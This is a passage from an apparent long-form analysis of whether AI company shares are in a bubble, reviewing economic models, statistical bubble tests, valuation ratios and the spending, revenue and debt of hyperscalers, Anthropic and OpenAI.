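Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, examines when denial spreads. The members of a group work on a joint project, receive bad news about it, and can either accept the news and stop or ignore it and carry on. They enjoy hopeful thoughts about the future, which gives each of them a reason to ignore it. A member's eventual payoff, before the cost of the work, is

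θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

where θ is the value of effort on the project and 1 − α is the weight of other people's effort in the payoff.

One person's denial makes denial more attractive to others if carrying on after bad news harms them. A colleague who keeps pouring money into a doomed project increases everyone's losses, which makes the truth more painful and the temptation to ignore it stronger. If carrying on still helps the others, as when a salesman stays cheerful through a mild recession, his denial improves their situation and makes the news easier to accept. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

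For a group to be able to settle into either shared realism or shared denial, the harm must also be large enough:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

Here q is the chance of good news at the start, and θ_H and θ_L are the values of effort after good and bad news. Suppose these values are 100 and −100, and q is 80 per cent. The left side is then 40 and the right side is 100(1 − α), so the condition holds only if the weight on others' effort, 1 − α, is more than 40 per cent. The members must also value hopeful thoughts moderately, because people who care little about them will face the facts whatever their colleagues do, and people who care a great deal will refuse to face them whatever their colleagues do.

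AI users don't meet these conditions. A subscriber to a disappointing chatbot loses very little when other people keep paying for it, and can cancel at any time. Bénabou's model therefore gives no reason to expect users' rationalisations to spread and push up share prices.

Employees of AI labs fit the model much better, at least if they hold a lot of their employer's shares and have skills that are worth less elsewhere. They all lose more if the company persists with a failing plan. Bénabou gives the example of the energy company Enron, whose employees kept an average of 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in its shares. Most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point. He also shows that attitudes tend to spread from managers to workers, because managers affect workers' fortunes more than the reverse. Krugman suggests that the boom might be "a tech-bro midlife crisis",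 in which long-established billionaires try to repeat their former glory. If he is right about the leaders, their staff would be prone to share the delusion.

Investors are only partly protected from shared denial. Owners of listed shares can sell them, and markets usually discourage denial, because when others build too much, prices fall and further building looks less attractive. But denial can still spread among owners of assets that are hard to sell, such as stakes in start-ups. Each person who keeps investing lowers the eventual price, which increases the loss other owners would have to admit on what they already hold. Stakes in private labs and half-built data centres seem to be assets of this kind.

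Bénabou cites evidence of self-deception from the American housing bubble. Managers who worked in mortgage securitisation, turning home loans into investments, were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who followed other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what they told their customers. Whether AI lab employees sell their shares when they can could provide similar evidence. The model also requires bad news for people to ignore, but much of the news about what AI can do has been good.

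### Why uncertainty can raise a price

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that a new technology's shares can soar and then collapse even if everyone behaves rationally. Part of their argument follows from the present-value formula. At a required return of 10 per cent, a company that will pay its owners $1 billion next year is worth $20 billion if the payments are sure to grow by 5 per cent a year. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent, the company is worth either $12.5 billion or $50 billion, an average of $31.25 billion. Expected growth is still 5 per cent, but uncertainty about it has raised the company's value by more than half.

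If growth turns out to be 2 per cent, the price falls by 60 per cent. Buyers had an equal chance of a 60 per cent gain, although the fall looks like a burst bubble.

In a 2009 paper, Pástor and Veronesi showed that prices can fall even when the technology succeeds. While the technology is used on a small scale, investors can spread the risk by owning other assets. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return. If the required return rises from 10 to 12 per cent, a company whose payments to shareholders grow by 5 per cent a year falls in value from $20 billion to about $14 billion.

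AI companies' profits are uncertain enough for this account to apply. But the calculation is very sensitive to the most optimistic forecasts. At 9.5 per cent growth the same company would be worth $200 billion, so even a slight chance of such growth can account for most of the average value.

### A small chance of an enormous payoff

Furman's defence of Anthropic's valuation, which he calls "small probabilities of infinity", takes this reasoning to its limit. Consider an invented AI lab whose shares are worth $1 trillion at the market price. If it comes to dominate the economy, it will be worth tens of trillions in today's money. Otherwise it will be worth $0.3 trillion. With p as the chance of dominance,

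value = p × value if it dominates + (1 − p) × $0.3 trillion

| Chance of dominance | Value if dominance is worth $20 trillion | If it is worth $50 trillion | If it is worth $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.4 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2% | $0.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 5% | $1.3 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $5.3 trillion |

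In the middle column, the price is fair if the chance is 1.4 per cent. At 1 per cent the shares cost about a quarter more than they are worth, and at 2 per cent they are a bargain. Investors would need the records of hundreds of comparable companies to tell those two probabilities apart, and no comparable companies exist. The payoff is just as uncertain, because a government might tax, break up or take over a company that dominated the economy.

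The argument is easier to check for all the labs together. Only one company can take over everything, so the labs' chances of doing so can't add up to more than the chance that any company will. If investors value four labs as though each had a 5 per cent chance, they are assuming a 20 per cent chance that one of the four will do it. Anyone who thinks that is too high should conclude that the labs are overpriced as a group, even if no single price looks absurd.

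### Caballero: an overpriced boom with lasting benefits

Prices can also affect the economy that they are supposed to reflect. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how investors could pay too much for AI and still leave the economy permanently richer. His model has three main parts:

1. AI equipment does work that people used to do. Adding equipment normally earns less and less because there are too few workers to use it. AI adds to the supply of labour, so the return stays level over a long stretch.
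2. More income goes to the owners of capital. As they grow richer they save more, and they accept a lower return on their savings.
3. Firms invest more when the stock market values their equipment at more than it would cost to replace.

The amount of capital in the economy, K, settles where a unit of capital pays just enough for its owners to keep it:

d(K) = q × [δ + ρ / (1 + θqK)]

The left side is the yearly payout. On the right, q is the price at which firms invest just enough to replace worn-out capital, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, ρ is the owners' impatience, and θ (unrelated to Bénabou's θ) is how strongly they want to hold wealth. The required payout falls as capital grows, because wealthier owners accept a lower return.

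With enough scope for AI, the two sides are equal at three amounts of capital. The economy uses little AI at the lowest amount and a great deal at the highest. The middle amount is a threshold. Above it, an economy with correct prices can continue to the high state, and below it the economy returns to the low state.

Correct prices never take an economy from the low state to the high one. Temporary optimism can. Suppose investors believe that AI capital earns an extra return that it doesn't really earn. They bid up its price, firms invest, and capital grows. Meanwhile, disappointing results wear the belief down:

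belief after t years = starting belief / (1 + h × t)

where h measures how fast investors learn at the start. The belief must stay strong enough until capital crosses the threshold, although less optimism is needed as AI capital builds up. The table uses invented numbers and assumes for simplicity that capital grows equally fast in both cases.

| Extra yearly return | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
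|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to keep the boom going | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Believed, if investors learn slowly (h = 0.25) | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Believed, if investors learn fast (h = 1) | 3.0% | 1.5% | boom over | | | |

The slow learners reach the threshold in year five. Prices still fall as the belief fades, but the economy keeps its capital and continues to the high state. The fast learners start equally optimistic, but their belief drops below the required level within a year. Prices then crash, and the economy slides back to where it began.

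Workers do well in this model. Their share of income falls, but their wages never drop below the starting level and end up higher if the boom succeeds. The owners of capital fund the boom by consuming less, and take the loss when prices correct. Interest rates rise during the boom but are lower in the high state than at the start.

Caballero's argument changed during 2026. In the January version of his paper, he called the high-price path "rational but fragile", and in a lecture that spring he said it was not a bubble. In the July revision, rational investors would never start the transition, so it requires a temporary overvaluation. The current version therefore doesn't support the claim that today's AI prices are rational.

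Caballero's model shows what could happen, but he doesn't fit it to real data. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so firms must keep replacing them to maintain the installed capital. He warns in his lecture that the high state may disappear if equipment becomes obsolete too quickly or if large government deficits absorb the savings it needs.

### Wachter and Wachter: what the spending implies

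Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from what companies are spending and ask how productive AI would have to be to justify it. They look at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and assume that these companies invest only when they expect at least to break even. The calculation goes as follows:

1. In 2022, before the boom, the five spent $155 billion. If they replace a quarter of their AI equipment each year, they owned about $620 billion of it.
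2. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2,452 billion, counting forecasts for the last two years.
3. If AI becomes m times as productive, a company that maximises profit wants m times as much equipment. To expand that much and replace what wears out over the four years, the five must spend $620 billion × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m].
4. Setting this equal to $2,452 billion gives m ≈ 2.7.

The spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its old level. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

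| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Addition to GDP | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the lowest figure is more than three times the top of Acemoglu's ten-year range for GDP. But Wachter and Wachter chose a probability of 50 per cent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. None of the probabilities come from investment data.

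The figure of 2.7 is less sensitive to the forecasts than it might seem. The 2027 estimate of $1,090 billion makes up 44 per cent of the total, and none of the five companies had formally forecast its spending for that year. If they spent $755 billion in 2027, the same as the forecast for 2026, the formula would give 2.4. If they spent half that, it would give 2.0.

The assumption that the companies aren't making a mistake matters far more. Wachter and Wachter accept that the method reveals only what managers believe, and that the investment may be a bubble. They write that if the boom in productivity doesn't happen, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Companies may also build too much because each expects to win the same customers. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The required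 rise in productivity then ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

For the years after 2030 they use share prices instead. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends. With a required return of about 8 per cent after inflation, that price implies dividend growth of about 7 per cent a year. Their model can produce that growth if a jump has a 4 per cent chance of happening each year. This part of the method can't test whether shares are overpriced, because it assumes that they aren't. If investors are too optimistic, the 4 per cent estimate is too high.

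Investment data could also be misleading. In Caballero's model, firms invest heavily because share prices are high, even though the extra return investors expect doesn't exist. An economist who applied Wachter and Wachter's method to that economy would infer a jump in productivity that never happened.

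## Statistical tests of share prices

In 2016 Eugene Fama, who would rather economists stopped talking about bubbles, said that a systematic way of identifying them would change his mind. It would have to "predict that there is some end to it", and he said nobody had found one. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) took up the challenge in *Bubbles for Fama*. Meeting it requires no theory of why investors overpay, only a rule that picks out possible bubbles before anyone knows how they end and enough history to count what happened next.

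### After prices double

Greenwood and colleagues sorted American companies into 48 industries and searched returns from 1926 to 2014 for run-ups. An industry qualified if its shares had returned at least 100 per cent over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It also needed a return of at least 50 per cent over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. Forty run-ups met these conditions, and 21 of them were followed by a crash, defined as a fall in prices of at least 40 per cent from a peak within two years.

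Larger run-ups crashed more often, both in the United States and in a second sample of 31 other countries:

| Minimum gain over two years, both outright and relative to the market | Crashed within two years, US | Crashed within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| None (all periods) | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama is still partly right. The 21 American industries that crashed lost 42 per cent on average over the two years, but the other 19 gained 46 per cent, so the average across all 40 was about zero. Someone who sold their shares in every industry that had doubled would have done about as well as someone who kept them. Health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65 per cent a year for another three years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices rose by a further 30 per cent on average before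 they peaked.

The odds are also less precise than they look. Even if the 40 cases were independent, 21 crashes would mean the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 68 per cent. They weren't independent, since software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment all qualified in the late 1990s as parts of one internet boom. The 80 per cent figure comes from just 15 run-ups.

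### Which run-ups crashed

Greenwood and colleagues next compared the run-ups that crashed with those that didn't. Before a crash, an industry's share prices had usually become more volatile from day to day. More of its companies had issued new shares, and its newer companies had risen faster than its older ones. The market as a whole also tended to be expensive.

Prices had often accelerated too. Greenwood and colleagues measure acceleration as the two-year gain minus the first-year gain, and a higher score is more worrying. If share prices in two industries double over two years, an industry that gained 50 per cent in the first year scores 50, while one that gained 10 per cent scores 90.

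Trading was just as heavy in the American run-ups that kept going as in those that crashed, although Scheinkman and Xiong's model of overconfident investors predicts heavy trading in a bubble. Sales growth didn't distinguish the two groups either, because it was high in both. People who defend AI shares by pointing to the companies' fast-growing sales are citing something that was also true of the industries that crashed.

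Anyone who tests eleven possible signs on 40 cases will probably find one that appears to work by luck. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for this with a procedure that accepts about one false sign in ten, and six of the eleven passed. Rising volatility and share issues also passed in the other countries.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the analysis on 68 American industries between 1871 and 1938, a period that mostly predates the original data. They found 52 booms and, as in the original study, prices were flat on average afterwards. But after an industry's share prices had doubled in a single year, both a crash and another boom were more likely than usual. Greenwood and colleagues had found only an 18 per cent chance of a further boom after a doubling, and a slightly lower chance after larger rises.

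If only crashes become more likely after a run-up, the run-up is a sign that prices have gone too high. If large gains also become more likely, it may show only that the industry's future is unusually uncertain, as Pástor and Veronesi's account of new technologies would predict.

Goetzmann and colleagues also use a stricter definition of a bubble, in which the fall has to wipe out the whole earlier gain. An index that goes from 100 to 200 and then drops to 120 has crashed by Greenwood's definition, but people who bought at 100 are still 20 per cent ahead. By the stricter definition, bubbles in the whole American market have been very rare. The market rose by at least 50 per cent over three years in 394 of the monthly windows since 1792. Within the next five years, it rose by that much again in 144 of these cases and lost the whole gain in 50. The windows overlap heavily, so these counts come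 from far fewer separate booms.

### Applying the test to AI shares

The S&P 500 rose from 5,973 on 7 November 2024 to 7,590 on 11 November 2026, a gain of about 27 per cent. Excluding dividends, AI shares would have had to gain about 127 per cent over those two years to qualify as a run-up.

Whether AI shares have had a run-up depends on which companies are counted. Chip makers, cloud companies and software firms belong to different industries in the standard classifications, and their shares haven't moved together. Adobe, which has been adding AI tools to its design software, had lost 38 per cent of its value in 2026 by early December, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). An analyst who builds an "AI index" today will also be tempted to choose the companies that have done best, which would make a run-up almost certain to appear. Greenwood and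 colleagues avoided this by using industry definitions that didn't depend on which shares had risen.

*Are we in an AI bubble?*, by Guo, reports a January 2026 interview in which Greenwood said AI shares looked expensive, though less so than at the peak of past bubbles. Volatility had risen in parts of the market, but there was little acceleration in prices. Shares such as Microsoft and Meta were rising, but not at an increasing rate. "I would say we're early bubble," he concluded. He based this judgement on the signs in his study and gave no probability of a crash.

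Of the signs of a bubble, new share issues changed most during 2026. In February, Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, told Fortune (2026) that there was no bubble, at least not yet, because companies weren't rushing to sell shares to the public. He said every bubble since the South Sea Bubble of 1720 had involved such sales. By June, with SpaceX about to sell shares, Lamont was warning of a bubble (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's record share sale followed in November.

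Two enormous share sales would barely change Greenwood's measure, though. He and his colleagues calculate the proportion of companies in an industry that went public or increased their shares by at least 5 per cent in the past year, which for software was 48 per cent in March 1999. In an industry of 100 companies, two more share sales would raise the figure by two points, however much money they brought in. Lamont's warning is reasonable if the amount of money matters more than the number of sellers, but the run-up study didn't test whether it does.

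### Price-earnings ratios

A price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. If a company pays out a fraction d of its profit and its payments grow at a constant rate g, the present-value formula gives a fair ratio of

P/E = d / (r − g)

where r is the return that investors require. A company that pays out half its profit, with r at 8 per cent, deserves a ratio of about 17 if its payments grow by 5 per cent a year and 25 if they grow by 6 per cent. Nobody can call a ratio too high without some view of growth.

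Analysts also have to choose which year's profit to use. The forward ratio uses the profit they expect over the next 12 months. Robert Shiller's version, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio or CAPE, uses average profit over the past ten years after adjusting for inflation, so that one very good or bad year doesn't distort it. At present the two give very different impressions of the S&P 500:

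| | Around the 2000 peak | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller's ten-year ratio | 44.2 (late 1999) | 40.3 (September) |
| Forward ratio | 24.4 (23 March 2000) | 17.7 (5 November) |

Shiller's ratio is the highest since the internet boom (Leger, *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, 2026), but the forward price-to-earnings ratio is below its ten-year average of 19.1 (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7*, 2026).

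The ratios diverge because profits have risen fast. Suppose a hypothetical company earned $3 a share in each of nine years and $8 in the tenth, and expects to earn $8 again. Its ten-year average is $3.50, so at a price of $140, Shiller's ratio is 40 and the forward ratio is 17.5. The shares are reasonably priced by historical standards if earnings stay at $8, but buyers will have paid about 47 times earnings if they fall back to $3.

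Profit forecasts for the S&P 500 rose by 34 per cent in 2026, while prices rose by only 7 per cent. Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet, had put the ratio of prices to forecast profits at 23.1 in October 2025, so it fell by almost a quarter in a year without a crash. Wang and Chen had pointed out in May that an overpriced market can correct through higher profits instead of lower prices.

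The change was even larger among technology companies. Their forward ratio was 30.3 in November 2024, compared with 22.2 for the whole index, according to a FactSet release carried by Publicnow. Two years later, their ratio was lower than the index's for the first time since 2017, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026), which cited Reuters. In 2000, by contrast, investors paid an unusually high price for each dollar of expected profit.

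These forecasts may be wrong. FactSet finds that analysts' year-ahead forecasts have been 5.9 per cent too high on average over the past 25 years. Correcting for an error of that size would raise the forward ratio only to about 18.7. Profits would have to be 27 per cent below forecast for the ratio to reach its March 2000 level. That could happen if companies cut their spending on AI, because the chip makers' profits come from that spending.

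Optimistic forecasts may also be a warning. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied highly valued American shares that soared and then crashed, and found that the most optimistic forecasts went with the highest risk of a crash, according to the abstract in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025). High forecasts also make the forward ratio look low, so a low ratio is less reassuring during a boom than in an ordinary year.

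Neither ratio is much use for timing, since valuations have limited power to predict returns over the next one to five years, according to Leger. His own model, based on Shiller's ratio, forecasts that the S&P 500 will return 1.3 per cent a year over the next 16 years, before inflation. Such a return could come from a crash followed by a recovery, or from prices that barely move for 15 years. The forecast also covers the whole market, most of which doesn't sell AI.

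### Tests for explosive prices

Another group of tests ignores profits and looks for prices that grow faster the higher they get. Peter Phillips and colleagues applied one to the technology-heavy Nasdaq index in 2011 and later extended it to series with several booms. As Wang and Chen set it out, the basic regression is

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

where yₜ is the price (or a ratio such as price to sales) in month t, and Δyₜ is its change since the month before. The ψ terms allow for momentum from recent months, α is a constant and εₜ is chance. The test is about β. If β is zero, the level of the price has no influence on its next move, and this is the null hypothesis that the test tries to reject. If β is negative, a high price tends to fall back. If β is positive, a high price tends to rise by more than a low one, and the series is explosive.

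Suppose a company's shares trade at 10 times its yearly sales and β is 0.05. Leaving out the other terms, the ratio rises by 0.5 in the first month, 0.525 in the second and so on, reaching about 18 after a year. If β were zero, the ratio would be expected to stay at 10.

A two-year boom can go undetected in a regression covering thirty years, so economists run the regression on many stretches, or windows, of the data. In the SADF test, every window starts at the first month and the end moves forward one month at a time. In the GSADF test, the start moves as well. Each test uses the window with the strongest evidence that β is positive. With 100 months of prices and a minimum window of 20 months, SADF runs 81 regressions and GSADF runs 3,321. Some of those would look explosive by chance, so the strongest result has to exceed a higher critical value than a single regression would.

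GSADF's moving start is useful for technology shares because its windows can begin after the crash of 2000 to 2002. If the data begin in 1995, every long SADF window includes that crash. The fall from high prices lowers the estimate of β and can hide a later boom.

A positive result shows that prices were explosive, not that investors were irrational. If a chip maker's sales double every year and its shares always trade at ten times sales, its share price will explode for a good reason. Wang and Chen therefore recommend testing ratios as well as raw prices. In this example the price-to-sales ratio stays at ten, so a test of the ratio finds nothing explosive. But a ratio can also rise for good reasons, for instance when investors learn that growth will last longer than they thought.

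The tests can also miss overpricing. In the rational bubble described earlier, a share worth $100 sold for $120, and the excess grew by 10 per cent a year. The share price rose by less than 2 per cent in the first year, too little for any test to detect. A share that sold for twice its value for ten years wouldn't look explosive either.

### The log-periodic power law

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues developed a model that tries to estimate when a boom will end. They assume that traders imitate one another, so that rising prices attract buyers who push prices up faster still. Growth like that can't continue, and the model looks for the date at which it becomes impossible:

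log p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)ᵐ + C(t_c − t)ᵐ cos[ω log(t_c − t) − φ]

Here p(t) is the price at time t, and t_c is the critical date, when the boom is most likely to end. A is the logarithm of the price on that date. B is negative in a boom, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how sharply the price accelerates. The last term adds waves; C sets their size, ω their spacing and φ their position.

Without the waves, and with invented values (a final price of $300, B = −0.5 and m = 0.5), the price behaves like this:

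| Years before the critical date | Price | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $110 | – |
| 3 | $126 | 14% |
| 2 | $148 | 17% |
| 1 | $182 | 23% |
| 0 | $300 | 65% |

With ω at about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the one before, so if the price peaks 24 months before the critical date, it peaks again at 12, 6 and 3 months before it. Even within the model, a crash may come before the critical date or not at all.

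Critics object that the formula fits too easily. It has seven adjustable numbers, and the analyst also chooses where the data begin. Most long rises include a few dips, and a formula this flexible can match many such rises. Wang and Chen warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of time window and that a loosely constrained model gives false alarms. In 2013 Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette rewrote the formula to make the fitting more stable, but this didn't add any test of its predictions.

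The example's gains of 14, 17 and 23 per cent could also belong to an ordinary boom that is about to level off. The curve becomes distinctive only in the last year, when a warning is least useful. Before then, very different critical dates can fit the same prices almost equally well. A close fit to the crash of 2000 in hindsight is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict crashes. Better evidence would be a list of predicted dates published in advance, including those on which nothing happened.

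A newer version by Cao and colleagues (2025) adds measures of media hype and sentiment. These could help with AI, where publicity strongly affects investment, but they also give the model more ways to fit past bubbles and still fail to detect the next one.

### Wang and Chen's framework

Wang and Chen explain how to run the explosive-price and power-law tests on AI shares, but they report no estimates of their own. Their contribution is a procedure for combining several kinds of evidence:

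1. Work out which companies are really exposed to AI, and separate those that earn money from it from those that only talk about it.
2. Estimate what each is worth under several scenarios, such as rapid adoption, fierce price competition or too many data centres.
3. Test for explosive growth in prices, in valuation ratios and in the gap between price and estimated value.
4. Measure hype, investor mood and sales of new shares, and check whether they are rising faster than the business.
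5. Ask whether the spending on AI infrastructure can pay for itself.

The gap in the third step is

residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated value)

Suppose a share costs $150. If AI spreads quickly, the share is worth $200 and the gap is −0.29, so it is a bargain. If rivals force the company to cut prices, the share is worth $75 and the gap is 0.69, so it costs twice what it should. A large gap may only mean that the analyst picked the wrong scenario, so Wang and Chen want to see a gap that persists and grows, together with explosive prices, extreme sentiment and weak revenue.

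They then place each part of the industry in one of four classes. A "buildout" has heavy investment backed by plausible cash flows, while a "boom" is more uncertain but has improving finances. In "bubble risk", prices are rising faster than the business is growing. A "fragile bubble" also depends on outside financing and has worsening costs or margins. They conclude that the industry shows "localized bubble dynamics" within a real technological revolution.

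Separating the parts of the industry is clearly better than asking about "AI" as a whole. But the framework gives no cut-offs for its classes and no rule for combining steps that give conflicting results. Such a conflict has arisen since Wang and Chen wrote in May, because the fall in the forward ratio suggests less danger and the large share sales suggest more. Two careful analysts could put the same chip maker in different classes, and Fama could fairly object that neither had made a prediction he could check.

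### Early alarms and the Tesla example

Tesla's shares have risen by about 2,000 per cent since Furman called them a bubble in April 2017. The price would now have to fall by 95 per cent to return to its level then.

This doesn't prove that the 2017 price was reasonable, since Tesla might have been a poor bet that happened to pay off. But a warning that has not come true after nine years is no help to an investor. Even so, Furman may be generalizing too much from one company when he refuses to make the same call about AI. In the run-up studies, about half of the industries whose share prices had doubled crashed within two years, so never giving a warning would also have been costly.

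Share prices often keep rising after a warning, and Tesla is an extreme case. Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell. Greenwood's rule would have flagged German technology shares in March 1998, 23 months before their peak. Indian technology shares rose by another 436 per cent after the rule first flagged them.

Overpriced shares can also stay high for a long time after their peak. Firstlinks' *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* describes Stolborg and Greenwood's findings on American shares that at least doubled within six months and later lost at least half their value. A quarter of them took more than a year to fall by half from their peak.

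Newspapers gave little indication of when shares would crash. Their talk of a bubble in Yahoo's shares was most common about a year before the shares peaked, and had fallen by half by the time of the crash. GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares soared in 2021, was an exception, because the press recognised that bubble as it happened. This evidence suggests that constant talk of an AI bubble is a poor guide to when AI shares might fall. It doesn't show that AI shares are safe, since the study of press coverage looked only at shares that eventually crashed.

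### Companies without a daily price

None of the price tests works on a company that hasn't listed its shares. A private lab has a new price only when it raises money or when staff and early investors sell some of their shares. If it raises money three times in two years, that gives three prices, which are too few for a regression to test whether growth is explosive. Volatility can't be measured either, so a private company's share price can look stable simply because its shares rarely trade.

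The prices that do exist can be misleading. If investors pay $1 billion for a tenth of a company, the headline valuation is $10 billion. But new investors often get the right to be paid first if the company is sold cheaply. That right makes their shares worth more than everyone else's, so the whole company is worth less than $10 billion. Wang and Chen note that such terms differ from deal to deal and are often secret, so even two headline valuations of the same company may not be comparable.

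The tests are therefore weakest for private labs and start-ups, where Wang and Chen most suspect a bubble. When one of these companies lists, it builds up a price history only gradually. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so they won't have a two-year price history until late 2028. Until then, the company's accounts are better evidence than its share price.

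## Company accounts: spending, revenue and debt

Users pay the AI labs, the labs pay cloud companies for computing power, and the cloud companies pay for chips and data centres. Investors can put money in at any point in this chain, but they will make a profit only if users eventually pay enough. Company accounts show how far the industry is from that point, though they go out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, so any argument that relies on 2025 revenue is probably badly wrong by now.

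### What the hyperscalers spend

A few very large cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, build most AI data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital expenditure of four of them, meaning their spending on long-lived assets. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. They also raised their plans for the whole year:

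| | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Some of the companies' spending has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery.

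The spending has used up most of the four companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from their business after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Microsoft did much better, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between it and rivals that increasingly have to raise money from investors.

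Capital expenditure also leaves out what companies have promised to buy later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. It had another $152 billion of leases and other obligations.

### What the labs earn and lose

Until October 2026, outsiders knew the labs' finances mainly from leaks. On 26 October Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the third quarter alone it was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

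OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. The Chinese financial news report *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (中财网, 2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. The investment newsletter *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI* (Sharp, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to pay for about $750 billion of computing and infrastructure by 2030.

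| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating result, latest quarter | profit of about $1.8 billion, after adjustments | loss of $13.5 billion |
| Cash and similar assets | $122 billion, before its share sale | $130 billion, in December |
| Computing commitments | $630 billion | about $750 billion |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. Part of the revenue gap comes from how the companies record sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, one lab may record $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while another records $80 of revenue and the same profit. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments also differ, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion.

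Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue. Almost all of the loss came from convertible notes, a kind of loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

Whether Anthropic otherwise made a profit depends on what counts as a cost. Tully calculates an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor who specialises in valuing companies, removes only $72 billion for the notes, which leaves a loss of more than $8 billion (Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*). Tully also removes several other items, including the shares that Anthropic gives its staff, and these probably explain most of the difference. Paying staff in shares uses no cash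 but gives them part of the company, so Damodaran's figure is the better guide for shareholders. Anthropic's ability to pay its bills depends on cash, and the business produced about $3.45 billion of free cash flow in those six months.

The amount Anthropic earns for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure has also risen quickly, from 67 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

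OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue, or a run rate, usually extends a short period's sales to a full year. A company that sells $4 billion in a month has a run rate of $48 billion, even if it sold far less in earlier months. OpenAI's version adds a projection of how much customers will use its products, so it is partly a forecast.

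Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, especially after a quarter in which revenue grew by 50 per cent. OpenAI says that its advertising business is growing fast and that the run rate of its business sales doubled in the third quarter. But its commitments would make a long pause in growth hard to sustain. Paying the $750 billion in equal parts from 2027 to 2030 would cost about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue run rate. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and at that pace its $130 billion would last just under three years.

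### How much revenue a data centre needs

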